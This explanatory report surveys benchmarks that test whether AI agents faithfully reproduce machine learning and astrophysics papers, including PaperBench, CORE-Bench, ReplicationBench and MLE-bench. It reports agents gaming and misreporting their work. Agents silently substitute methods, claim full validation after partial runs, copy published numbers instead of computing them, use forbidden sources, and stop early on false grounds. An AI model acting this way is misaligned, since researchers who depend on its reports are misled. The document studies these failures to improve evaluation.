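# AI agents reproducing machine learning papers as a test of whether they follow a written research plan

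## What does it mean for an agent to follow a research plan faithfully?

Researchers can test an AI system by giving it a published paper, asking it to repeat the experiments, and comparing its code, runs and results with the text. Most of these tests use machine learning papers because the experiments happen entirely on computers, so an AI system can do every step, from installing the software to measuring the final number. The tests help show which papers' results can be reproduced. They also help show whether an AI system runs the experiment a person has written down or a different one.

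The systems under test are agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a command line. An agent writes code, runs it, reads the output and picks the next step. The program around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, the prompts, some form of memory and the rules for when to stop.

In some research groups, a human already decides what to test and approves a plan, an agent builds and runs the experiment, and the human relies on the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes this arrangement inside the company. Anthropic says its Claude models match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, while people still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. Part of its evidence is a task in which Claude must speed up a piece of training code. The average speedup rose from about 3 times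 in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

An agent asked to speed up a program can choose its own method, and any rewrite that runs faster and passes the correctness checks counts as a success. A research plan specifies the method as well as the goal. If the plan calls for the full dataset and the agent trains on a tenth of it, a good score doesn't make up for the change, because the human will draw conclusions about the full-dataset experiment, which nobody ran.

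*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user reports about delegated work, classifies 763 reports (11.5%) as "execution deviation", in which the agent departs from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed on with the user. People post about failures more readily than about successes, so the figure is not an estimate of how often agents deviate.

### A paper as a stand-in for a plan

A published paper makes a good test plan because experts wrote it, its procedure can be divided into steps, and its outcome is on record. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) divides 20 machine learning papers into steps that a grader can check one at a time. New research has no recorded outcome to compare against, and *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new hypothesis may take years or decades to validate.

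Still, a paper is a different kind of document, written after the work is over for readers its authors want to convince. In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, Medawar (1964) argued that it is, in the sense that papers misrepresent the thinking that produced the work, not that they get the facts wrong. Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”*, sum up his complaint as one about a sanitized account.

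The methods section is a weak point for an agent, although it is the one part of a paper that Medawar passed as OK. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two losses on the way from research to paper. Papers leave out failed experiments and abandoned approaches, and they also leave out much of the detail needed to run the work, since reviewers can be convinced without it. To measure the missing detail, the researchers took the 8,921 grading requirements that experts had drawn up for PaperBench papers and looked for each one in the paper itself. The papers fully specified 45.4% of all the requirements and 37.3% of those about writing code. Missing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which the experimenter picks before training) made up about a quarter of the gaps. Liu and colleagues are proposing a replacement for the scientific paper,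 so they have a stake in finding gaps, and a competent programmer could presumably fill many of them easily. But each gap leaves several procedures compatible with the text, a problem usually called underspecification.

A paper is in one respect harder to follow than a good plan, because a plan's author can fill the gaps in advance or answer questions along the way. But a paper is also easier to follow because it leaves out the dead ends, and somebody has already made the method work at least once.

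### Four requirements

The specification is the written description of what the agent has to do, such as a paper, a methods section, or an experiment plan. A deviation is any difference between the specified procedure and the one the agent carried out, and it is a silent deviation if the agent's report does not disclose it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, illustrates silent deviation. In its typical failures, the write-up describes work that is similar to what the agent did but not the same.

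Some deviations from a plan matter much more than others. Suppose a training run exceeds the memory of the graphics card. An agent can process each batch in smaller pieces and add up the results, which leaves the experiment essentially intact, or it can shrink the images from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64, which makes it a different experiment. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, sets out four requirements for a faithful reproduction. Its audit of 30 reproduction runs includes a failure to meet each one.

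1. The code contains the method that the paper describes. One agent had to reproduce a system that retrieves documents and then generates an answer from them. The generator would not compile, so the agent put in an exact-match text lookup. The metrics came out right, with no training at all.
2. The data, preprocessing, training and baselines (the rival methods that serve as a comparison) are the specified ones. In a run on PEGASUS, a text-summarization model, the download of the pretrained weights failed. The agent trained from scratch instead, which invalidated the comparisons.
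3. The experiment can test the claim at the scale on which it runs. In small runs, simple networks beat U-Net, the image-segmentation network whose advantage the original paper had shown. The code worked correctly, and the conclusion came out backwards.
4. The results support the conclusion. An agent working on DDIM, an image-generation method, evaluated one of three required configurations, skipped the baselines, and claimed full validation.

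A program can finish without an error message and still fail on every count. The U-Net case is perhaps the most difficult for a human checker, because comparing the model code with the paper reveals no errors.

A reduced-scale run is an experiment with less data, training or scope than the specification calls for. Such runs are often good practice, since ten minutes on a few samples will catch a crash that would otherwise waste a day. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference for their benchmark, *RECLAIM*, and found small trial runs in 45 of 73 successful attempts and 148 of 299 failed ones. Small runs become a problem when an agent uses their results in place of the full run's.

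### Fidelity and result match

Fidelity is how closely the agent's work matches the specification, regardless of the result. Result match is agreement between the agent's number and the published one, within a stated tolerance. Yu and colleagues write the tolerance as |m − m*| / |m*| ≤ ε, where m is the reproduced value, m* is the published value and ε is the permitted relative error. They also require the method to beat its baseline in the reproduction if it did so in the paper.

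A hypothetical experiment shows how following a plan can differ from matching the paper's results. The plan is to train an image classifier on 50,000 photos for 100 epochs (passes through the data), once with random cropping and once without, keeping everything else the same. The published accuracy is 84.0% with cropping and 81.0% without. Each reproduced accuracy counts as a match if it is within one percentage point of the published one.

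| What the agent runs | With cropping | Without | Faithful | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models as specified | 83.6% | 81.2% | yes | yes |
| Both models as specified | 81.9% | 81.3% | yes | no |
| The cropping code crashes; the agent drops it and gives that model a larger network | 84.3% | 81.2% | no | yes |
| Both models, but on 5,000 photos for 10 epochs | 58.0% | 60.5% | no | no |

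A run that follows the plan but fails to reproduce the paper's result is still informative. Perhaps the paper omitted a setting, the random starting point was unlucky, or the original gain was due to chance. The run with the larger network is the most worrying because its results look like a confirmation but provide no evidence about cropping. The small run may lead the agent to report that cropping hurts, though it shows only that cropping doesn't help in the first ten epochs on a tenth of the data.

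A new plan has no published number to compare with the agent's result, so the last column of the table can't be filled in. The human has only the agent's result, its report and, with enough patience, the code and logs. Fidelity to the plan therefore matters more than matching a published result to anyone who wants to delegate new work.

Agents often follow a paper's method faithfully and still fail to reproduce its result. Salunkhe and colleagues count 76 of 400 runs that executed a faithful pipeline but produced results outside tolerance, slightly more than the 73 that reproduced the result. They had no human attempt on the same machines to compare with, so they cannot separate agent error from ordinary variation. Wang and colleagues show how much results can vary when the text leaves choices open. Their example is an astronomy paper that reports a spread of about 2.7 kiloparsecs for a population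 of old stars around the centre of the galaxy. The agents ran every combination of three ways to select the stars, two ways to mask the sky, and a distance correction applied or left out. The twelve answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one matched the paper. The paper included the correction, but the agents did not connect it with this calculation until they saw its effect. Even among the six runs that applied it, five did not match.

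Agents also sometimes match a paper's results without following the research plan. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) reports on scripts that were supposed to recompute a table from a paper but just printed the expected values. In seven of 30 such cases, the agent converted the paper's PDF to text and copied the table. In three others, the researchers had obscured the table, and the agent inferred the numbers from the surrounding prose.

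One remedy is to grade fidelity by itself. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a language model as the grader and instructs it to judge adherence to the plan while ignoring the plan's quality and the task's success. The grader does not penalize retries or extra steps unless they displace a planned step. If the agent openly revises its plan, the grader switches to the revised version. That seems fair for a plan the agent wrote itself, but it is too lenient for a plan a human has approved, since a revision the human never saw is still a deviation. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, give another reason to check adherence directly. Without such a check, nobody can tell whether a programming agent solved a problem by the intended strategy or had seen the answer in its training data.

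### ReplicationBench

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure both faithfulness to the original method and correctness of the result. It splits about 20 peer-reviewed astrophysics papers into just over 100 tasks, most of which have a numerical answer. The agent gets the dataset, the manuscript with the answers masked, and up to six hours, but it may not use the original code.

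An automatic check measures correctness. The papers' authors set a tolerance for each value, and a task counts only if every value in it falls inside. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22%. Ten authors judged faithfulness by reading the logs of three agents working on the authors' own papers. They rated each agent out of five for its grasp of the task and for the quality of its execution, and rated cheating separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 4.26 for grasp and 3.39 for execution. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored lower on both, and all three scored lower on execution than on grasp. Each author rated only their highest-scoring paper, so the ratings probably overstate the agents' performance.

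The scores come from 2025 models and are now out of date, but Ye and colleagues' notes on individual runs are still useful. One paper the agents had to reproduce separates the light from certain galaxies into a narrow and a broad component, then studies the gas behind the broad one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the separation reasonably well in the first task. In the next task, despite an explicit note to reuse it, the agent wrote new code that fitted a single component and marked the broad component as absent. Anyone reading the output would conclude that the agent had looked for a broad component and found none, when it had never looked. By the last task, the calculation was mixing quantities from the two components. Ye and colleagues remark that an expert can spot such errors, but a non-expert may well not.

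Having experts read an agent's work is expensive, and Ye and colleagues argue that grading the final results can replace much of that reading, since those results depend on the whole process. This works best when the right result is hard to reach by a wrong method. One task asks how many stars in a catalogue meet four conditions, and an agent that skips a condition is unlikely to get the correct answer of 864,268, whereas an accuracy of 84% is much easier to reach without following the plan. The answers must also be hidden from the agent. When Ye and colleagues left them in the manuscripts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19% to 46%, which they attributed to copying, while Claude Sonnet 4's did not improve. And a wrong answer is poor evidence that an agent departed from the plan, as the twelve star calculations show.

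### Rerunning code and rebuilding a method

An agent has more room to deviate when the original authors release less. If they publish their code, data and trained model weights, the agent can install the software, run their script and read off the result. The code contains all the small choices that the paper omits. Without the code, the agent has to rebuild the method from its description and make those choices itself.

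RECLAIM sorts its papers into three tiers by what is available. In the Run tier everything is available, in Retrain the weights are missing, and in Reimplement there is no code. The best agent in each tier reproduced 41%, 27% and 15% of the papers respectively. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. Of the 73 successful runs, 58 used the authors' own script. An agent can depart from the paper even when it only reruns the released code, because for seven papers the released files give a setting that differs from the one in the text.

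Anthropic reports that success on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to rerun released code, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to close to the maximum fifteen months later. That is good evidence that agents can operate other people's software. But a new experiment plan usually comes without finished code, so results from tests where agents must write the code themselves are a better guide for deciding whether to give an agent such a plan.

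## How much of the work does each benchmark specify in advance?

Rerunning released code and rebuilding a method from a paper differ in how much of the work is specified in advance. The least specified tasks give the agent only a dataset and a score to maximize, so it has to decide nearly everything itself. Four benchmarks cover this range fairly well.

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a paper's code and data to run. *PaperBench* supplies the paper but not the code. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supplies a research question, an outline of the method and a code repository with the relevant scripts removed. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) supplies a dataset, a task description and a metric.

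| Benchmark | The agent receives | The agent decides | The grader checks | Bearing on following a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (hardest level) | Code, data, a README file | How to install the software, what to run, where to find the answer | Answers to questions about the output | Tests whether the agent can operate a finished procedure |
| PaperBench | The paper | How to turn the text into code, plus every setting the text omits | Thousands of separate requirements | Tests how much of a written method the agent carries out |
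| EXP-Bench | A question, a method outline, partial code | The details of the design and the missing code | Design, code and conclusion, against the original study | Tests whether the agent fills in an outline as the original researchers did |
| MLE-bench | A dataset, a task, a metric | The whole method | The score of the agent's predictions | Tests engineering skill, with no method to follow |

PaperBench and EXP-Bench provide the most direct evidence of whether agents follow a plan, because both describe a method and have the agent write the code for it.

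Other benchmarks cover intermediate levels of specification, as RECLAIM does with its three tiers. AutoExperiment, as Salunkhe and colleagues describe it, removes up to five functions from a working repository, so the experimenters can set how much the agent has to write. In FIRE-Bench, according to *TruthInsightBench* (2026), the grader compares the agent's claims with the original study's findings, so it assesses the conclusions and not the procedure. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), instead orders replication benchmarks by task size, starting with single lines of code. A larger task doesn't always leave more open, since writing one function from a vague description can leave the agent more to decide than rerunning a whole paper.

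### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests computational reproducibility, which means getting a study's results again from its own code and data. People often fail at this too. Siegel and colleagues looked at a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tried to reproduce machine learning papers, and only 18 of the 28 papers with code and data were completely reproducible.

The team built the benchmark from packages on CodeOcean, a website where scientists publish a paper's code, data and software environment together. They narrowed 5,090 packages to 90 from computer science, medicine and social science, and set aside 45 of those for testing. Each had to run in under 45 minutes, start with a fairly simple command and give stable results. The team also reproduced all 90 themselves. Because of these checks, an agent's failure should not be due to a fault in the paper, but the tasks are also tidier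 than much of the code that researchers publish.

Each paper yields a task at three levels of difficulty, for 270 tasks in all:

- Easy: the agent receives the output of a successful run and has to find the answer in it.
- Medium: the agent receives a Dockerfile (a recipe that rebuilds the software environment) and instructions for running it.
- Hard: the agent receives the README file but no Dockerfile. It has to install the software, work out the right command, run it and find the answer.

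The questions concern specific outputs, such as a network's test accuracy after epoch 10, and the agent has to answer every question about a paper correctly. The correct answer is the code's output, even if the paper reports a different value. Because outputs can vary randomly between runs, the team ran each paper's code three times and accepted answers inside a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next run's value 95% of the time. If the three values have mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the interval is x̄ ± 4.30 · s · √(1 + 1/3), or about five standard deviations either side of the mean. If all three runs agree exactly, s is zero and the interval is a single number, which later caused problems.

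In 2024 the best agent was GPT-4o in CORE-Agent, a version of the general-purpose scaffold AutoGPT that the team had adapted to the benchmark. It solved 60% of the Easy tasks, 58% of the Medium ones and 21% of the Hard ones. In the original AutoGPT, the same model solved 7% of the Hard tasks. Agents got stuck installing software, sometimes trying to install the same library repeatedly, and a larger budget helped only a little. On Medium tasks, AutoGPT sometimes didn't follow the instruction to use a Docker command, and instead read the README file and tried to set up the code by hand.

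The CORE-Bench team declared the benchmark solved in a December 2025 note, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. They had just reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the Hard tasks with the CORE-Agent scaffold. Then Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and it scored 78%. Carlini also noticed that the grader was marking correct answers wrong. After checking by hand, the team accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks and dropped a ninth, which needed a dataset from a dead link. These changes raised the score to 95%.

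Some of the grading errors occurred because the intervals had shrunk to a single number, so a difference in the last decimal places counted as a failure. Others occurred because questions could reasonably be read in more than one way. Nobody had noticed these errors while agents were scoring around 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

Switching scaffolds accounts for 36 of the 53 points between 42% and 95%, and the grading corrections account for the other 17. This split is rough because corrected grading might also have raised the 42%. Opus 4.1, however, did worse in Claude Code, scoring 42% compared with 51% in CORE-Agent. The team suggests that newer Claude models may be tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, hinder stronger ones. A full run of Opus 4.5 also cost less in Claude Code,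 at $87 compared with $169 in CORE-Agent, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

### The 2026 follow-up to CORE-Bench

By June 2026, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, had reviewed the logs of successful and failed runs. They found errors in 15 of the 45 Hard test tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 had at least one problem. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which matplotlib, a Python plotting library, assigns colours. Another required only counting the rows in a data file that met a condition. Early agents had seldom got far enough for these problems to matter.

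Agents could also take a shortcut by remembering the papers, which are public. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a similar benchmark, with 221 tasks from 54 papers, that removes titles, authors and research goals from the files so that agents have to use the code and data.

Nadgir and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. They kept tasks in which an agent had run only the part of the code that the question needed, or had written a short script of its own, as long as the computation was right. This is sensible if the aim is to get the number, but it means that even the corrected benchmark does not require the agent to carry out a paper's whole procedure.

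Scores stayed near the maximum. Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks, and several other agents missed only one. To test whether the skill carried over to other fields, the researchers assembled a second set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. They ran twelve configurations of Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold for programming, which solved between 84% and 100% of the tasks. Each task is worth more than five percentage points, so the differences between configurations mean little, but the general level is clearly high.

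The effect of the scaffold is less clear than the 2025 note suggested. On v1.1, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a much smaller gap than the earlier 42% against 78%. The comparison is loose because the tasks and grading had changed, but part of the original gap may have come from the benchmark. GPT-5.4 still scored 95% in Codex CLI and only 51% in CORE-Agent. The scaffold's version can matter too, since GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one release of Codex CLI than in a later one. A score from one combination of model and scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to how well another will carry out a plan.

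How agents responded to broken code is more relevant to following a plan than their scores are. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause of the problem and fixed it, and 68% of the time when they abandoned the original code and rewrote it. Agents may resort to rewriting when the code is hardest to repair, which would make rewriting look worse than it is. But the gap was just as large on the 26 papers where agents had tried both approaches.

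One paper's code crashed because the folder path was too long for the system that loads data in parallel. Several agents worked this out, turned off parallel loading and got the right result by running the paper's code. On the same paper, GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent found an input folder that looked empty because the links to the data were broken. Instead of repairing the links, it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experimental condition.

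The researchers also measured reliability by running five agents five more times each and asking them afterwards how confident they were. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but gave an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so asking an agent would not help a human decide which runs to check. This is a more serious problem than underconfidence, which would be easy to correct for on its own. Confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but failed commands had no relation to whether the final answer was right.

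The CORE-Bench team predicted in *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, which launched the benchmark, that better scores would lead to agents useful to scientists. Nadgir and colleagues tested this with a small randomized experiment. Five of the study's authors each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, using GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI for five papers and no generative AI for the other five. The study covered 20 papers from machine learning and social science, and each session could last up to three hours.

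Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 unaided sessions hit the time limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it completed the job without help once the human had started it. Under its instructions, the agent could fix paths and software versions but not change a script's scientific logic, and it had to stop and ask after two or three failed attempts at the same error. In one session it spent a long time on the wrong approach, then stopped as instructed and proposed another, which worked once the human approved it.

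This is decent evidence that agents save time on real papers, but weaker evidence about anything else. The participants co-wrote the study and knew when they had an agent, and half the papers had won awards. The experiment measured how long the sessions took, but it can't establish how often the answers were right because nobody had verified in advance what the code should produce.

### EXP-Bench

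A researcher who delegates an experiment may write only a few sentences about the method and expect the agent to work out the rest. EXP-Bench comes closest to this situation, with 461 tasks from 51 papers published at NeurIPS and ICLR in 2024. A language model grades the agent's design (which variables to change, which to hold constant and in what order to proceed), code and conclusion against the original study, and a separate program checks that the code runs. In 2025 the best agent, o3-mini in the OpenHands scaffold, got everything right on 0.5% of the tasks, although agents scored up to 35% on single aspects such as the code. Those models are long out of date, but a problem with the test's design remains. An outline leaves room for several sound experiments and the answer key contains only one, so an agent that makes a different but defensible choice can lose marks without disobeying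 any instruction.

### MLE-bench

MLE-bench does not prescribe a method. Its 75 tasks are old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the model that makes the best predictions on a dataset. In the standard setup, the agent has 24 hours and one graphics card. It submits a file of predictions, and the grader compares the file's score with those of the original human competitors.

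The agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on Kaggle, where the thresholds depend on the number of teams. Bronze goes to the top 40% when there are fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 when there are 250 to 999, and the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more. In a competition with 1,500 teams, the agent would need to finish in the top 150 for bronze and the top 75 for silver. The main result is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. This standard is demanding, since Chan and colleagues could find only nine people who had won medals in 75 different competitions.

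The benchmark's rules exist to prevent cheating. The agent must make its predictions with a model it has built and may not look up solutions, and a program compares the agent's code with popular public entries. The benchmark is otherwise, in Chan and colleagues' words, "agnostic to the methods used to solve it".

In the first results, from October 2024, the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle. It won medals in 16.9% of competitions. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% with AIDE, but in 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. In those two, agents often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite an instruction to keep improving the score for the full 24 hours. AIDE prevented this by prompting the model repeatedly until time ran out. Chan and colleagues worried that the models might remember the competitions, so they rewrote the descriptions to disguise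 them. GPT-4o scored about the same, which suggests that its results didn't depend much on recognizing the competitions, though this may not hold for later models.

Scores have since risen more than fourfold. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Pro² Agent* that their system won medals in 70.7% of competitions within 24 hours, matching the best earlier result in their comparison, and 76.0% within 48 hours. Each figure comes from a single run. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports an average of 70.2% over three 24-hour runs. In Pro² Agent, the lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote all of the code under a larger model's supervision, so stronger models could probably raise scores further.

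The leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository had an even higher entry in February 2026, at 77.8%, but its developers acknowledged using leaked test answers. The best entry not marked as using leaked answers scored 61.3%. The leaks come from flaws in the competition data. In one competition, for example, the task is to predict whether an online request for a free pizza succeeded, and the data include the name of the person who gave the pizza. OpenAI has postponed the repairs to a second version to avoid invalidating existing scores.

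Medals are also a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) cites a competition to recognize cactuses in aerial photographs, where 150 teams have a perfect score of 1.0 and a submission that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. A difference of a few points between two agents may therefore be due to luck on a few crowded leaderboards, but a rise from 17% to over 70% is far too large for luck to explain.

These results show that agents can prepare data, train models, find bugs and manage a long run, all of which they need to do to carry out any research plan. But as Salunkhe and colleagues point out, a high score doesn't show whether the agent can run a method that somebody else has prescribed.

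Pro² Agent tests one change at a time to learn which ones help, and a reviewing agent rejects code that unnecessarily alters anything else. The system therefore has a small plan to follow, but the medal rate doesn't measure how strictly it followed that plan.

Winning medals may call for habits that would spoil a planned experiment. Suppose a researcher plans to train a small network to detect melanoma in skin photographs, once with a certain colour adjustment and once without, to see whether the adjustment helps. On MLE-bench, it would make sense to replace the small network with a large pretrained one, average the predictions of several models, and drop the colour adjustment as soon as it seemed to lower the score. The agent could win a medal this way without showing whether the adjustment helps the small network.

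## How does PaperBench turn a paper into a checklist, and what do its scores show?

Unlike MLE-bench, PaperBench gives the agent a prescribed method to follow. OpenAI built the benchmark by breaking each paper into a long list of requirements. More than nine in ten of these concern the procedure rather than the published results, but an agent's score combines both kinds. The scores that developers and researchers reported in 2026 range from about 19% to 93%, partly because they used different versions of the test.

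### From paper to rubric

PaperBench uses 20 Spotlight and Oral papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Starace and colleagues left out papers that were purely theoretical, needed several machines for training, depended on closed models such as GPT-4, or required new data from human participants. A paper also had to describe its method in enough detail for someone to reproduce it from the text, so these papers probably make better plans than most.

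Each paper has a rubric of grading criteria. Two research engineers drafted each rubric and one of the paper's original authors then checked it. This took several weeks per paper. The team approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. When an author clarified a vague point in the paper, the team put the clarification in an addendum, which the agent receives with the paper. The addendum also lists parts of the paper that the agent can ignore.

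Each rubric is a tree of requirements. The root is the requirement to reproduce the paper's core contributions. This is divided into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per paper.

One of the papers introduces a reinforcement learning method called functional reward encoding. The paper's rubric has a branch for implementing the methods, which contains a branch for the new network, which in turn contains a branch for the part that encodes rewards. One leaf on that last branch requires the code to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down. An agent could easily do this step differently, and a human who looked only at the final results would be unlikely to notice.

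The agent never sees the rubric, so it can't tailor its work to it. But the agent also has to judge for itself which experiments matter, and it can lose marks by choosing badly even if it runs the chosen experiments exactly as the paper describes them.

### From submission to score

In the original experiments, the agent worked for up to 12 hours on a machine with one graphics card. It could browse the web, but it could not use the authors' own code or anyone else's reproduction of the paper. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and checked the matches by hand. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs (six by Gemini 2.0 Flash, three by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4o) and scored those runs zero. This search can't detect code that a model memorized during training.

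The agent submits a folder of code with a script called reproduce.sh, which should run all the experiments from the beginning. PaperBench copies the folder to a fresh machine and runs the script there. If the code worked only because of something the agent had installed by hand, it will fail. The rerun also separates results that the code produces from results that the agent typed into a file.

The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although they were allowed up to 12 hours. Starace and colleagues estimate that a human expert would need at least several days to reproduce each paper. Much of that time goes into writing code, but 5.5 minutes is still very short for a set of machine learning experiments. Most of the scripts probably crashed or ran much less than the papers describe.

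Each leaf belongs to one of three types:

- Code development (3,674 leaves): the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of some part of the method.
- Execution (4,076 leaves): running the script carried out a particular step.
- Result match (566 leaves): the output of that run agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

One paper in the set tries to forecast which examples a language model will start getting wrong after an update. A code leaf in its rubric requires code that generates a certain model's predictions on a test set and scores them. An execution leaf requires the agent to have removed one component of a forecasting method and evaluated what remains on every dataset in one of the paper's tables. The matching result leaf requires the forecasts to score worse without that component. The agent can pass this leaf without coming close to the published numbers, because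 only the direction of the effect matters.

The leaves all have weights, which reflect their importance and not their difficulty, and so do the branches. A leaf scores 1 or 0. A branch scores the weighted average of the items directly below it:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here, s is each item's score and w is its weight. Repeating this calculation up to the root gives the paper's score, and the benchmark score is the unweighted average over the 20 papers.

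### Why one score cannot measure fidelity

In a small example rubric, one branch covers the main experiment and has a weight of 3, and the other covers data preparation and has a weight of 1. The main experiment branch has a code leaf with weight 1, an execution leaf with weight 1 and a result leaf with weight 2. Two agents both pass everything in the data branch but differ on the main experiment.

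| | Code (1) | Execution (1) | Result (2) | Branch one | Branch two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | pass | pass | fail | 50% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Agent B | fail | fail | pass | 50% | 100% | 62.5% |

Both agents score (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.625. Agent A built and ran the paper's experiment but got a different answer, while Agent B got the paper's answer some other way, perhaps with a simpler method. As in the earlier cropping example, only Agent A's run is evidence about the planned experiment.

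The benchmark's grading allows for a case like Agent B. The judge grades each leaf separately, and for result leaves it sees the output files and the log but not the source code. A program that wrote the published numbers to a new file might therefore pass a result leaf, although it should fail the code leaf for the same experiment.

Changing the weights would not solve the problem. If the result leaf had a weight of 1, agent A would score 75% and agent B 50%, which looks more sensible. But an agent that matched agent A on the main experiment and failed branch two would also score 50%.

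A leaf can also fail for different reasons. The agent may have run out of time and left out a component, or it may have replaced the component and run the rest of the experiment on the substitute. Both failures score zero, but substitution is more dangerous because the results look complete. None of the three leaf types covers disclosure, so an agent gains no points by admitting to a substitution.

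Separate scores for the three types of leaf are more informative than the total. Code leaves come closest to measuring how closely the agent followed the plan, since each checks a detail of its program against the written method. Execution leaves show whether the agent's code carried out the planned steps.

### How reliable is the judge?

A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues use a language model as the judge. For each leaf, the judge receives the paper, the addendum, the requirement and the relevant files. If there is too much code to read at once, it ranks the files by relevance and reads those at the top. It writes down what a correct solution would look like, looks for one in the files, and gives a pass or a fail. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, grading one attempt cost about $66. The team estimates that a human would need 12 hours at $100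 an hour.

To check the judge, the team built a second benchmark, JudgeEval. They took partial reproductions of five papers, graded every leaf by hand, and compared the judge's verdicts with their own. The measure of agreement is F1, which combines precision (of the leaves that the judge passed, the share that deserved it) and recall (of the leaves that deserved a pass, the share that got one):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

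The o3-mini judge scored 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.49. The larger o1 model scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper. The o3-mini judge scored 0.94 on result leaves and 0.82 on execution leaves, but only 0.72 on code leaves, which matter most for fidelity. This is probably because comparing a number with a table is easier than deciding whether a program implements what a paragraph describes.

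The judge got about one verdict in six wrong. Over hundreds of leaves, some of these errors will cancel out, so the total is more reliable than any single verdict. This helps with ranking agents, but not with checking whether a particular agent used the loss function in the plan. If a judge is consistently too lenient, the errors won't cancel. Starace and colleagues also leave it to future work to test the judge on submissions designed to fool it.

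### The 2025 results

The first agents ran in BasicAgent, a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less.

All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, reporting that they had finished or had hit a problem they could not solve. Starace and colleagues had already reworded the instructions to discourage this. The models usually justified stopping by wrongly claiming that they only had to reproduce part of the paper.

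The team then built a variant called IterativeAgent, which has no tool for ending the task and prompts the model to work step by step until time runs out. With it, o1's score rose to 24.4%, and o3-mini's rose from 2.6% to 8.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1%, possibly because the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better.

The breakdown by type of leaf shows where the points came from:

| Attempt | Total | Code | Execution | Result |
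|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1% | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts, three papers only | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The agents earned almost all of their points for writing code. They could implement a good part of what a paper described, but they rarely got the code to run as a complete experiment and almost never reproduced the published findings.

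After reading some of the logs, Starace and colleagues remarked that the models were good at writing multi-step plans but failed to carry them out. In early trials, some models had described how they would reproduce the paper without writing any code. This is an impression, not a measurement, and it concerns the agents' own plans. But it fits the gap between the code and execution scores well, and that gap suggests that in 2025 an agent's grasp of a plan was a poor guide to whether it would do the work.

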